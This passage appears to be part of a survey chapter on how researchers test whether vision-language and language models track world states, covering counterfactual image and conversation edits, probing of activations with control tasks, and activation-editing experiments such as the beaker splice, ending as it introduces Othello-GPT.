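Researchers used pairs of pictures well before they could edit pictures convincingly. The balanced dataset that Goyal and colleagues built in 2017 paired a question with two similar photographs that called for different answers, so a model couldn't get both right from the wording of the question alone. But two photographs differ in many ways besides the one that matters. Modern image editors can come closer to changing only one thing.

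Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used such edits to make pictures contradict what models have learned. They gave 91 animals an extra leg. They also altered car and shoe logos, national flags, chess positions and the grids of board games, usually by a single element. Another set contained optical illusions changed so that the well-known answer became wrong, and a further set contained patterned grids with one odd cell. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

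Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered subjects. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and they gave the familiar answer 75.70% of the time. Accuracy was about 2% for animals and board games and 26% for chess pieces. The illusions raise the average because their questions have only two possible answers, and the models scored 51% on them, which is about chance. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%.

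A model might give the familiar answer because it can't see the extra leg, or because it sees enough but answers from the prior. Vo and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation by removing the backgrounds from the images. The background doesn't affect how many legs an animal has, so a model that counts legs should give the same answer without it. Instead, average accuracy rose to 38%, and the share of familiar answers fell to 35%. The models had therefore failed both requirements, since they mostly missed the change in leg count and their answers often changed with the background. Only about half of the familiar answers that disappeared became correct, and the rest became other wrong answers, so the models also count poorly.

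Some newer models do much better. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), which describes a family of models from ByteDance, reports that on the same benchmark Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21%, GPT-5.2 scored 28%, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% and Seed2.0 Pro scored 77%.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, more carefully separated errors caused by the prior from errors caused by poor counting. They made 554 pairs of pictures, mostly with small counts, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models, answering without extended reasoning, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. Of the answers to altered pictures, 39.1% were the familiar count and only 11.4% were some other wrong count. The questions offered four options, but lucky guesses explain little of the score, because the models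 still got 46.8% of the altered pictures right without options. The models also gave the familiar count much more often when something had been removed from the picture (64–67% of answers) than when something had been added (22–36%).

Saying "parrot" instead of "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models took the familiar count from recognising the parrot in the picture, not from the question. A test that withholds the picture can miss this kind of failure, because a model asked about "this animal" needs the picture to identify it, even if it never counts the legs.

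For everyday photographs, a strong prior may do more good than harm. Suppose one photograph of a dog in 100,000 shows five legs, and what a model sees in a particular photograph favours five legs over four by a thousand to one. By Bayes' rule, four is still a hundred times more probable. But two of Alzahrani and colleagues' results count against defending the models' familiar answers as a sensible bet. People who saw the altered pictures for a few seconds counted correctly on 97.5% of them, so the pictures contain enough evidence to outweigh the prior. (Each answer was the majority view of 25 people, who would have been less accurate individually.) And a warning in the prompt that some pictures were altered and counts might be unrealistic should greatly weaken a sensible prior, yet with it the models' average accuracy rose only to 53.8%. Letting four of the models reason at length helped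 by a similar amount, about four percentage points.

The effect also varies with the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's score fell from 93% on original pictures to 15% on edited ones for counting, and from 61% to 32% for medical images. For industrial images, it rose from 73% to 85%. Perhaps GPT-5 tends to report defects in industrial parts, which would raise its score if the edits add defects and lower it when the parts are sound. A test that used only the edited pictures would have overstated GPT-5's ability to read industrial images.

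### Altered conversations and stated rules

In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026) made small changes to conversations between two people and asked yes-or-no questions about them. In one example, A asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage and B replies, "he didn't". Changing one word, so that B replies "he did", puts oranges in the garage. Other changes replace one thing with another, swap two things, alter a number, turn "all" into "some" or "and" into "or", or insert an implausible detail, such as a birthday cake that changes colour whenever someone claps.

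Some of these alterations change the right answer and others don't, so the benchmark tests both requirements. It also reports robust accuracy, which counts a conversation as correct only if the model answers the original and every altered version correctly. The table gives results on the conversations that the researchers altered by hand.

| Model | Original | Altered, answer should change | Altered, answer should stay | Robust accuracy |
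|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4% | 71.9% | 69.2% | 42.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 78.6% | 74.1% | 74.4% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.5% | 74.8% | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0% | 55.4% | 45.1% | 14.3% |

All the models in the study are old or small, so these figures are weak evidence about the best current ones. Robust accuracy also looks worse than it is, because a model has to get every version of a conversation right. The percentages imply about four altered versions of each conversation, or five versions with the original. A model that was right three times in four, with its errors scattered at random, would get all five right only 24% of the time. The better models did so 49% of the time, so their errors must be concentrated in certain conversations.

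The third column counts only the answer to the altered version, so it doesn't show whether a model changed its answer. Llama-3.2-1B scored 55% in that column by saying no to almost everything. It got 96% of the questions right when the answer was no and 11% when it was yes. On a larger set of computer-generated conversations, the same model said no nearly as often and reached a robust accuracy of 47.8%, close to the best score in the table. The difficulty of scoring well on robust accuracy therefore depends on the mix of correct answers within each group of versions.

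Vashistha and colleagues also looked for the parts of a network that cause the errors. Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward block, which processes each position in the text separately. They set this block's output to zero in one layer at a time and measured accuracy again, calling a layer useful if accuracy fell and harmful if it rose. In Phi-3.5-mini, layers 2, 9 and 16 were useful, while layers 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31 were harmful. The harmful layers lowered accuracy most on questions about conversations where "and" had become "or", and least on those where two things had swapped places.

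They suggest that the harmful layers contain shortcuts or misleading signals. That is possible, but a rise in accuracy doesn't show it. Phi-3.5-mini got 86% of the questions right when the answer was no and 66% when it was yes, so disabling a layer could have raised accuracy just by making the model output yes more often. And with 32 layers to try, disabling a few of them might produce small gains by chance. A better test would check whether disabling a harmful layer makes the model's answers change when the facts do.

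The benchmark *PhysLang* (2026) pairs 2,000 short episodes in a physics simulation with general rules, such as "red blocks are heavy", instead of particular facts. Five kinds of neural network predict how the blocks will move, which tests whether their predictions depend on the words. When the experimenters shuffled the language, prediction errors rose by 50–296%. *PhysLang* interprets this as reliance on fragile correlations, but what the rise means depends on what the shuffling did. If it attached the wrong rules to the episodes, even a network that used the rules properly would do worse. If it only scrambled the words within a rule, the meaning of "red blocks are heavy" would still be easy to recover, and the rise would show that the networks failed to ignore an irrelevant change.

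When two rules contradicted each other, the networks predicted something in between. *PhysLang* concludes that they use language as a weak hint about what will happen, not as a constraint on it. But contradictory rules have no correct outcome, and training a network to keep its average error small encourages intermediate predictions. The evidence for this conclusion would be stronger if the networks also made intermediate predictions when one rule clearly overrode the other.

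### Changing the scene or changing its description

A test of whether a model follows a description is easily mistaken for a test of whether it follows the scene. In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) showed seven vision-language models pictures of physical situations and asked them to write out the initial state, what changes and the resulting state, along with an answer. This exposed errors that the answers alone would have hidden. According to an automatic checker, the written account was invalid for 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's correct answers and for 42% of those from the weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

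In a further test, Bourigault took a correct written account, edited one physical variable in it, for example by reversing a force, and recorded whether the model's answer changed. The closed models changed their answers in 84.1% of cases on average. The edit changed only the account, while the scene stayed the same, so this result doesn't show that the answers track the scene. To answer from a picture by way of a written account, a model has to turn the picture into the account and then the account into an answer, and this test measures only the second step. A model that misread every picture could still score 100%. If the prompt also included the original picture, a changed answer would mean that the model had followed the text even though it contradicted the picture. Bourigault concludes only that the models are sensitive to the content of the account.

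The figure also needs a baseline, because answers can change often even when no physical fact has. In another test, Bourigault asked Claude Opus 4.7 for the answer without a written account. The answer changed in 84% of cases, and accuracy fell from 73% to 31%. Removing the account changes the task a lot, so an edit to an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a block, would be a fairer comparison. It would also help to count only cases where the answer changes to the correct new one.

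The reverse test fixes the scene and changes only the instruction. *STAGE* (Jin, Liang and Shen, 2026) applied this test to OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A movement counted as different only if the new instruction changed it more than 95% of paraphrases of the original instruction did, so about 5% would count as different even if a new target had no more effect than new wording. When the instruction named a different object, 6.8% of movements passed this threshold. When it identified the new object by its position, 7.7% did. A separate vision-language model picked out the right object in 100% and 95.8% of these cases, respectively, which suggests that the instructions were clear. Another robot model, Octo, did better, with 42.7% of its movements passing the threshold when the instruction named a different object.

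### Edits that look odd or give away the answer

A counterfactual test assumes that the edit changes the intended fact and nothing else that the model could use. This is hard to guarantee when an image generator makes the edit. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four, so people had to inspect the pictures and reject the bad ones. Alzahrani and colleagues also checked every pair by hand, and their human scores show that the altered features were easy to see.

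Even a successful edit can leave traces that affect the result. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with photographs, an image generator painted over the relevant object to make the mismatched pictures, while the matching pictures were unedited originals. The word for the object may have become less likely partly because the painted region looked strange. The experimenters could check this by having the generator redraw the object in the matching pictures too. Their text experiment doesn't have this problem, because each version of the note contains an ordinary noun.

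If the edits follow a pattern, a model can learn it. Every altered animal in Vo and colleagues' benchmark has exactly one extra leg, so a model that added one to the usual number whenever an animal looked odd would get all of them right without counting. The benchmark has been public since 2025, so newer models' high scores may partly reflect practice on similar pictures, though the scores alone aren't enough to tell. Alzahrani and colleagues' edits are harder to exploit because they add and remove parts in varying numbers. Either set would benefit from a picture such as a dog with blue ears and four legs, which looks just as odd but for which the familiar answer is correct.

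Editing a text can change how hard a question is as well as its answer. In one of Vashistha and colleagues' examples, A asks whether B left oranges in the garage, and B replies, "I left the watermelons there." The reader has to infer that the oranges are somewhere else. In the altered version, B says, "I left the oranges there," and a model can find the answer by matching words. Other edits change what a speaker suggests without settling the facts. "Some grapefruits are in the playroom" suggests that not all of them are, but it would still be true if they all were. A model that reads "some" as allowing for "all" would be marked wrong, even though it had followed the change in wording.

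Training on minimal pairs carries a similar risk, because a model may learn to recognise the edits. Bourigault trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer valid accounts of a scene to copies with a single error. The trained model chose the valid account 84% of the time for kinds of error it had seen in training and 79% for new kinds. When the invalid account was one of the original model's own mistakes, it chose correctly 71% of the time. Bourigault thinks the artificial errors are too clean, since a model's own mistakes can be ambiguous or run through several steps.

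## Reading the state from a model's activations

The tests so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. They can show that an answer failed to follow a change, but they give only indirect evidence of whether the network failed to encode the change or encoded it and still gave the answer its prior favored. To tell these cases apart, researchers train a small classifier, or probe, to predict the fact from the model's activations.

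### How a probe works

Suppose a model reads stories in which people open and shut a door. A researcher who wants to know whether its activations encode the door's position would proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in the later steps can change it.
2. Run it on many stories and save its activations at a chosen layer and position, such as the word "door". Each story yields a list of numbers, h.
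3. Label each list with the true state of the door at the end of the story.
4. Train the probe to predict the label from the list.
5. Test the probe on stories that were not used in training.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts "open" if the total, w·h + b, is above zero. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with one or more layers of its own between the activations and the prediction. It has higher capacity, meaning it can learn more complicated rules.

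Capacity matters because a powerful probe can compute things that the model hasn't. Suppose one activation is +1 if the door started open and −1 if it started shut. Another is +1 if nobody has moved the door since, and −1 if someone has moved it once. The door is now open exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1. No weighted sum reproduces that product, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four combinations right. A nonlinear probe can learn to multiply the numbers and get all four right, even if the model never computed whether the door is open.

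*Tracking World States with Language* (2025) points out that probing also needs access to a model's internals, which differ from one model to the next. Outsiders therefore can't probe most commercial models, and the experiments below use small or openly available ones.

### Beakers and rooms

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used probes to answer Bender and Koller's argument that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They studied two language models, BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million). Each has an encoder, which turns the input text into activations, and a decoder, which writes the output. Li and colleagues first trained the models further to continue texts about one of two small worlds.

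The first world, Alchemy, has seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each text lists their contents ("the first beaker has 2 green") and then gives human-written instructions to drain a beaker, pour one into another or mix the contents. The text fully determines the state, but a reader has to work out the result of each instruction. The second world, TextWorld, generates text adventures in which a player walks through rooms, opens containers and picks things up. Some facts remain unknown because the player hasn't seen everything. Li and colleagues trained another copy of BART to predict the facts from the text and labelled a fact unknown where its predictions were uncertain, so some of the labels depend on another model's predictions.

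They broke each state into propositions, such as "the second beaker has 3 red" or "the chest is open". For Alchemy, the probe worked like this:

1. Write out every possible content of a beaker as a sentence, run each sentence through the same encoder, and average its activations into one list of numbers, e.
2. Run the encoder on the story and average its activations over the words that gave that beaker's initial contents. Call the result h.
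3. Apply a linear transformation to h, and choose the sentence whose e has the largest dot product with the result, e·(Wh + b).

These encoders process the whole text together, so the activations at an early word can reflect later instructions. A probe can therefore look for the final state in the activations at the words that describe the initial one. For TextWorld, a similar probe used the activations at every mention of an object to classify each proposition as true, false or unknown.

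The table gives the share of single entities (in Alchemy, beakers) for which the probe got everything right, and the share of whole states.

| Source of the prediction | Alchemy, beakers | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on T5 without the further training | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
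| Probe on BART without the further training | 69.3% | 1.1% | 91.1% | 23.2% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| No change: always the initial state | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Always the most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The scores for whole states are much lower than those for single beakers because the probe must get all seven beakers right. If a probe were right about each beaker 75.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all seven right 14.0% of the time, which is almost exactly the T5 probe's score for whole states.

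Li and colleagues concluded that language models trained only on text encode simple representations of meaning. They supported this with an experiment that swapped activations between two texts, which tests whether a model uses what it encodes. On the probing results alone, TextWorld gives better evidence than Alchemy. The TextWorld probes recovered the whole state about half the time, compared with 14.4% for the best baseline, a network trained only on the TextWorld texts. In Alchemy, the trained networks beat the untrained one by only about ten points per beaker, and the baseline that ignores every instruction came close behind.

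### What the 75% consisted of

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalysed the Alchemy result by checking which beakers the probe got right. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers still had their initial contents. Another 24.9% had contained liquid and were now empty, which is also easy to predict because "drain the fourth beaker" is enough to tell that the beaker ends up empty, whatever it held before. These trivial cases make up 87.6% of the test, and only the remaining 12.4% require combining the initial contents with the instructions.

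The probe was right on 86.8% of the trivial cases and 3.1% of the others. The overall score is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of case is:

0.876 × 86.8% + 0.124 × 3.1% = 76.0% + 0.4% = 76.4%,

which is within about a point of the published figures. Of every 1,000 beakers, the probe got about 764 right, and only four of those were cases that required tracking.

In the original paper's error analysis, the probe for BART was wrong about 13.3% of unchanged beakers and 44.6% of changed ones. Its wrong predictions were all either the beaker's initial contents (36.8%) or "empty" (63.2%). Combining these figures with Kim and Schuster's gives an estimate of what the probe predicted for every 1,000 beakers, though only an approximate one, because the two analyses imply slightly different overall scores.

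| What happened to the beaker | Number | Predicted initial contents | Predicted empty | Predicted other contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 627 | 544 (right) | 83 | 0 |
| It was emptied | 249 | 46 | 203 (right) | 0 |
| Its contents changed in another way | 124 | 46 | 74 | 4 (right) |

So the probe in effect predicted either "as it was" or "empty". It predicted "empty" for about 80% of emptied beakers, 60% of beakers that had changed in some other way and 13% of unchanged ones. Much of what it detected may therefore have been whether any instruction had acted on the beaker. This is still a fact about the state, and the encoder had to carry it from the instruction back to the words about the right beaker, but it is much less information than what the beaker contains.

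The whole states that the probe got right do little to change this. The no-change baseline got none right, so every state had at least one beaker whose contents differed from the start. To get a whole state right, the probe therefore had to get a changed beaker right, but that beaker could simply have been drained.

Kim and Schuster say the set-up could be at fault, and they don't conclude that the models fail to track the beakers. They went on to build a cleaner task with objects in boxes. Some evidence suggests that the linear probe missed part of what the activations contained. When Li and colleagues trained a full BART decoder to write out the final state from the same activations, it got 53.5% of whole states right, compared with 7.55% for the linear probe. But a decoder is a powerful network and may have followed the instructions itself. The 53.5% figure also mixes trivial and non-trivial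 cases. On average, only 12.4% of a state's seven beakers are non-trivial, which is fewer than one per state, so many states may contain none.

The original paper included the no-change baseline, so the problem was partly visible from the start. But beating that baseline by 12 points only shows that a probe does more than repeat the initial state. To find out what else it does, we need separate scores for the trivial cases and the rest.

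### Random labels and untrained networks

Probes had already raised a similar worry in the study of grammar. A probe might learn to label words as nouns or verbs simply by memorising the usual label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could memorise by giving it a task with nothing else to learn. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 grammatical labels at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. They called this a control task, and defined selectivity as

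selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They probed ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, and found that probes with nearly identical accuracy differed greatly in selectivity.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

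The large nonlinear probe learned meaningless labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Shrinking the nonlinear probe's hidden layer to ten units barely reduced its accuracy, which suggests that it didn't need the extra capacity.

Another comparison is with an untrained network, which has the same design as the model but random weights, so whatever a probe recovers from it can't come from what the model learned. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version of ELMo in which the part that combines information from neighbouring words was untrained. Selectivity differed more, at 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising individual words with the trained layer.

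The random labels have to let a probe use the shortcut that the experimenter is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early an activation came. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept the higher success rate of early positions but removed any other link between activations and labels. All 50 main probes beat the second control.

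An experimenter could apply the same idea to the beakers by shuffling the final contents among beakers with the same initial contents. A probe that only read the initial contents would do equally well on the shuffled labels, which would have made the 75% look much less impressive. To detect the probe's other shortcut, the experimenter would have to shuffle only among beakers that had also undergone the same kind of instruction.

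Li and colleagues tried reading facts about one object from the activations for another, which is close to a control task. In Alchemy, this did barely better than always answering "empty", so the information about a beaker was at the words for that beaker. In TextWorld, accuracy per entity fell by only one to three points. The description of the room may have spread through all the activations, or the probe may have relied partly on regularities shared by all the games, which had the same room layout.

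### Does the probe work out the state itself?

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that the activations encode a property or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, replied that there is no difference. On their account, probing measures the mutual information between a property and the activations. Applied to a state S and activations R, this is

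I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R) ≥ H(S) − H_q(S | R),

where H stands for uncertainty, as before, and H_q(S | R) is the average loss of a particular probe q. Every probe gives a lower bound, and a better probe gives a closer one. A researcher should therefore use the best probe available, however complex.

This argument has an awkward consequence, which they draw themselves. The model computes its activations from the text, and processing can't add information about the state. So if X is the text, then

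I(S; R) ≤ I(S; X).

In Alchemy, the text completely determines the state, so a good enough probe could decode the state from the words without using the model. If encoding means only that the information is present, then a page of printed instructions also encodes the final contents of the beakers.

Researchers want to know whether the model has already done some of the computation needed to work out the state, so they need to measure how easily a probe can extract the state as well as whether it can. Pimentel and colleagues agree that ease of extraction needs a more formal definition. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to convey the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that needs a complicated rule or many examples scores worse under this measure, even if its final accuracy is high.

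Using a linear probe is a cruder way to address the same problem. Li and colleagues expected theirs to be too weak to compute the state from the wording, and its recovery of almost no whole states from the untrained network supports this. But a linear probe can still combine cues that the model has left separate, if adding them up is enough. It can also miss a state that the model has computed but encoded nonlinearly.

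Control tasks answer the objection less well than they may appear to, because they measure how well a probe memorises arbitrary labels, whereas the worry about states is that a probe might compute them by following a rule. A probe that could multiply two numbers but memorise very little would fail on random labels and still work out whether the door is open. Its selectivity would be high even if the activations did not encode the door's state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property.

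Low selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe scored 74.48% on random labels, even though other tests had shown it to be the most selective of those compared. The paper explains that control tasks are based on the assumption that activations don't help predict random labels, but activations that identify the word will help if the labels depend on the word.

Untrained networks are a more direct test of whether a probe computes the state itself, because their activations still depend on the text. If a probe could follow the instructions by itself, it should have some success with them. The decoder that recovered 53.5% of whole states from BART recovered none from the untrained baseline. This is evidence that the trained encoder helped, though perhaps only by putting the text in a form the decoder could easily use. Random weights may scramble the text so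 badly that even a capable probe can't use it. A fairer comparison would give the probe activations from the model's first layer, where the words are clear but the network has done little to combine them.

### A complete description or the facts needed for a task

Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, question our assumption so far that a model that tracks its environment should encode all of the state. A model that only has to report how many items each box contains can keep a count and forget what the items are. A probe for their identities would then fail, even though the model had kept everything it needed.

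They borrow a theory of state abstraction from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs by reward. An abstraction is a function φ that treats some different states as the same, and the theory sorts abstractions by what they preserve:

- The *raw state* includes everything, even facts that never matter, such as the names of containers.
- A *world-preserving* abstraction keeps whatever is needed to predict the result and reward of every action.
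- A *value-preserving* abstraction keeps only how good each action is in the long run. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a, where Q\* is the highest total reward the program can expect after taking a.
- A *policy-preserving* abstraction keeps only which action is best.

Their own names for the last three are "world-irrelevant", "Q\*-irrelevant" and "π\*-irrelevant", which refer to what each abstraction leaves out.

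To test which of these a model encodes, they designed a task in which the four differ. A model controls an agent standing before a row of containers. The model reads the current and target locations of everything, and has to list the moves that get from one arrangement to the other. Given only examples in the prompt, Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) succeeded 3% of the time and Mistral 2%. After training on the task, Llama 2 succeeded 88% of the time and Mistral 92%.

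The researchers then trained nonlinear probes on the activations at the last position of the text, from which the model predicts its next word. They corrected the probes' scores for chance with the formula used for blind baselines and called the result a recovery rate. Chance here means guessing at random, with each answer guessed as often as it occurs. In the trained models, the probes did well on the facts that determine the next move, such as which object to handle next and in which direction it lies. They did poorly on the location of every object, and the recovery rate for container names was only about 15–20%. Training on the task raised the recovery rates of several goal-related facts by 40–70 points but left those for locations and names almost unchanged. When the researchers changed the task so that a previously irrelevant fact mattered, the trained model encoded that fact too.

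They conclude that the models keep what serves the goal and mostly discard the rest, but "discard" is too strong. When the probes also had access to activations at the words for the objects and containers, they recovered the container names perfectly and the objects' locations over 90% of the time. This isn't surprising, because the text states these facts, and a transformer can look them up through attention whenever it needs them. The result shows that the models don't gather a complete description at the point where they choose the next word, though they may still have one spread over the rest of the text.

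The distinction also affects what a successful probe shows. In the board game Othello, a list of the legal moves reveals most of the position. Li, Cao and Cheung point out that a probe that recovers the board from a model trained to predict legal moves may therefore have found only what that task requires. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that other researchers have probed for positions in chess and checkers and for the layout of mazes. Those probes may also have found only what the training task required.

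### An agent's map before and after it reasons

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which raises the question of when they encode the state. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved towards a goal on square grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. At each step the model received the whole grid as text, with one token per cell, so it never had to remember or infer where anything was.

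The researchers saved the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and again at the end of its reasoning. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a cell's coordinates whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Applying the probe to every cell produces a map of the grid.

On 11 × 11 grids, a nonlinear probe labelled 75.7% of cells correctly and a linear one 39.1%. The researchers infer that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly, though the nonlinear probe may also have scored higher because it had more capacity to compute the labels itself. The experiment also needs a baseline that uses only the coordinates. If every grid has a wall around its edge, as the example in the prompt does, that baseline could label 40 of the 121 cells correctly.

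In these maps, the probe's best guess for the position of the agent or goal was on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids, but the probe also marked many neighbouring cells as agent or goal. Arghal and colleagues attribute this blur to the model's uncertainty. It may partly come from the probe's training, since they repeated examples of the rarer kinds of cell until all kinds were equally common. This made agents and goals far more common in the training data than in a real grid, which biases the probe towards predicting them.

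This matters for their most interesting claim, that many of the model's bad moves are reasonable given its internal map of the grid. They worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. If the decoded map matches the one the model uses to choose its moves, more than half of its mistakes come from errors in where that map places things.

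However, other figures in the study suggest that many of the errors in the decoded map come from the probe rather than the model. If the errors were mostly the model's own, its moves should fit the decoded map better than the true grid. But averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of its moves were right on the decoded map, while 86.9% were right on the true grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87%, depending on grid size, were right on the true grid. Moves can also fit a wrong map by luck, because there are only four directions and often more than one is right. To measure this, the experimenters could shift the agent and goal on the true grid in random directions, by about as far as the decoded map misplaces them, and count how many of the model's wrong moves would be right on the shifted grids.

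They found a clearer contrast between the activations before and after reasoning. The map's accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after, and the agent and the goal became harder to find, while the next move became easier to read. A second probe, trained to predict the model's next ten moves at once, got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions, but the probe got the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

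The researchers varied the size of this probe to check that it wasn't planning the route itself. They argue that if it were, larger probes should do consistently better. In their tests, a probe with two layers beat one with four. The check is fairly weak, because a larger probe can also do worse with only 3,000 routes to learn from.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing its surroundings towards choosing a move. This fits the finding that models encode what their goal requires, and it has the same limitation. By the end of its reasoning, the model may have written down its decision, and it can still consult the grid in the prompt, so a map that fades from the final activations may still be present elsewhere in the model.

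Even if a map can be read from a model's activations, it may not guide the model's moves. The researchers ran the model with the agent or the goal in a different place, then copied activations from those runs into the original runs, including at the positions they had probed. When they copied one layer at a time, the model's move didn't change in any of 456 attempts.

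## Editing the encoded state: does the model use it?

A probe can read a fact from a model's activations even if the rest of the network doesn't use that fact. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe two ways this could happen in a model that predicts moves in a board game. The activations might record only the list of moves, and a probe that had learned the rules could work out the position from that list. Or they might encode the position in a form that no later layer uses. Poor predictions can't show whether a model lacks the state or fails to use it. When *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) judged models by their predictions, the models tracked states less well than earlier probing had suggested, and the paper concluded that they were "either not capturing the world state or not using it".

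To test whether the model uses the encoded state, researchers edit the activations. In the door example, they would run the model on a story that ends with the door open, change the activations until a probe classifies the door as shut, let the model finish its computation, and check how its output describes the door.

### From a successful edit to a used encoding

If the model now says that the door is closed, the argument that it uses its encoding of the door runs as follows:

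1. The edit changed what the activations encode about the door and nothing else that matters.
2. The words changed to what would be right if the door were shut.
3. They changed because later parts of the network worked out the answer from the edited encoding.
4. Those parts use the encoding in the same way when nobody edits it.
5. Therefore the model ordinarily uses its encoding of the door.

An edit can change a model's answer as expected without showing that the model uses the encoded state. Activations at a single word encode many things, so copying them from a story in which Ana shut the door may also copy the information that Ana is in the room. The changed answer is also weak evidence if other edits would have produced it too. With only two possible answers, an edit that merely disrupted the network might produce the expected one half the time.

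The objection to premise 3 is that an edit may directly change which words the model is likely to produce. The direction that encodes a shut door could overlap with one that makes the word "closed" more probable. A better test is therefore to ask the model about a consequence of the door being shut, such as whether Ana can walk straight into the next room. Premise 4 fails if the edit affects the answer through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs.

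A failed edit is also ambiguous, because the network may store the same fact in several places. When Arghal and colleagues edited single layers without success, for example, other layers could have supplied the original position.

### The beaker swap

Li and colleagues tested whether BART and T5 use their encodings of beakers by combining activations from two texts. Both texts described the same initial contents, but one then described draining the first beaker, and the other described draining the second. The researchers took the encoder's activations for the first text and replaced those at the words describing the second beaker with the corresponding activations from the second text. If the decoder, which writes the continuation, gets each beaker's state from the activations at the words describing it, it should treat both beakers as empty, although neither text described both as empty.

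The researchers counted a continuation as consistent with a beaker being empty if it contained no instruction to drain the beaker, pour from it or mix its contents. To check this automatically, they used computer-generated instructions and models fine-tuned on them.

| Model and activations | Consistent with first beaker empty | Consistent with second beaker empty | Consistent with both |
|---|---|---|---|
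| BART, first text | 96.2% | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| BART, second text | 24.1% | 87.7% | 16.1% |
| BART, spliced | 86.7% | 64.8% | 57.7% |
| T5, first text | 93.0% | 40.8% | 37.9% |
| T5, second text | 37.9% | 87.2% | 29.1% |
| T5, spliced | 86.8% | 84.5% | 75.4% |

Even a perfect splice wouldn't reach 100%, because the models sometimes use a beaker that the text has just drained. If these errors were independent for the two beakers and occurred at the rates in the table, BART would score about 84% and T5 about 81% on a text that really drained both. By that rough standard, the splice nearly succeeded for T5 but fell well short for BART.

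The decoder therefore uses something encoded at the words for a beaker, which is better evidence than the probe's 75% accuracy. But every altered beaker had been drained, which is one of Kim and Schuster's trivial cases, so the splice may have transferred only a marker that the beaker should be left alone. A harder test would splice in a beaker whose contents had changed from two units of green to three of brown, and check whether later instructions used the right amount. A useful control would splice in a beaker untouched in both texts, which should change nothing.

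### Othello-GPT

The most thorough series of edits concerns a small network that processes moves in the board game Othello, not language. Two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on discs several squares away, and a single move can change many discs.

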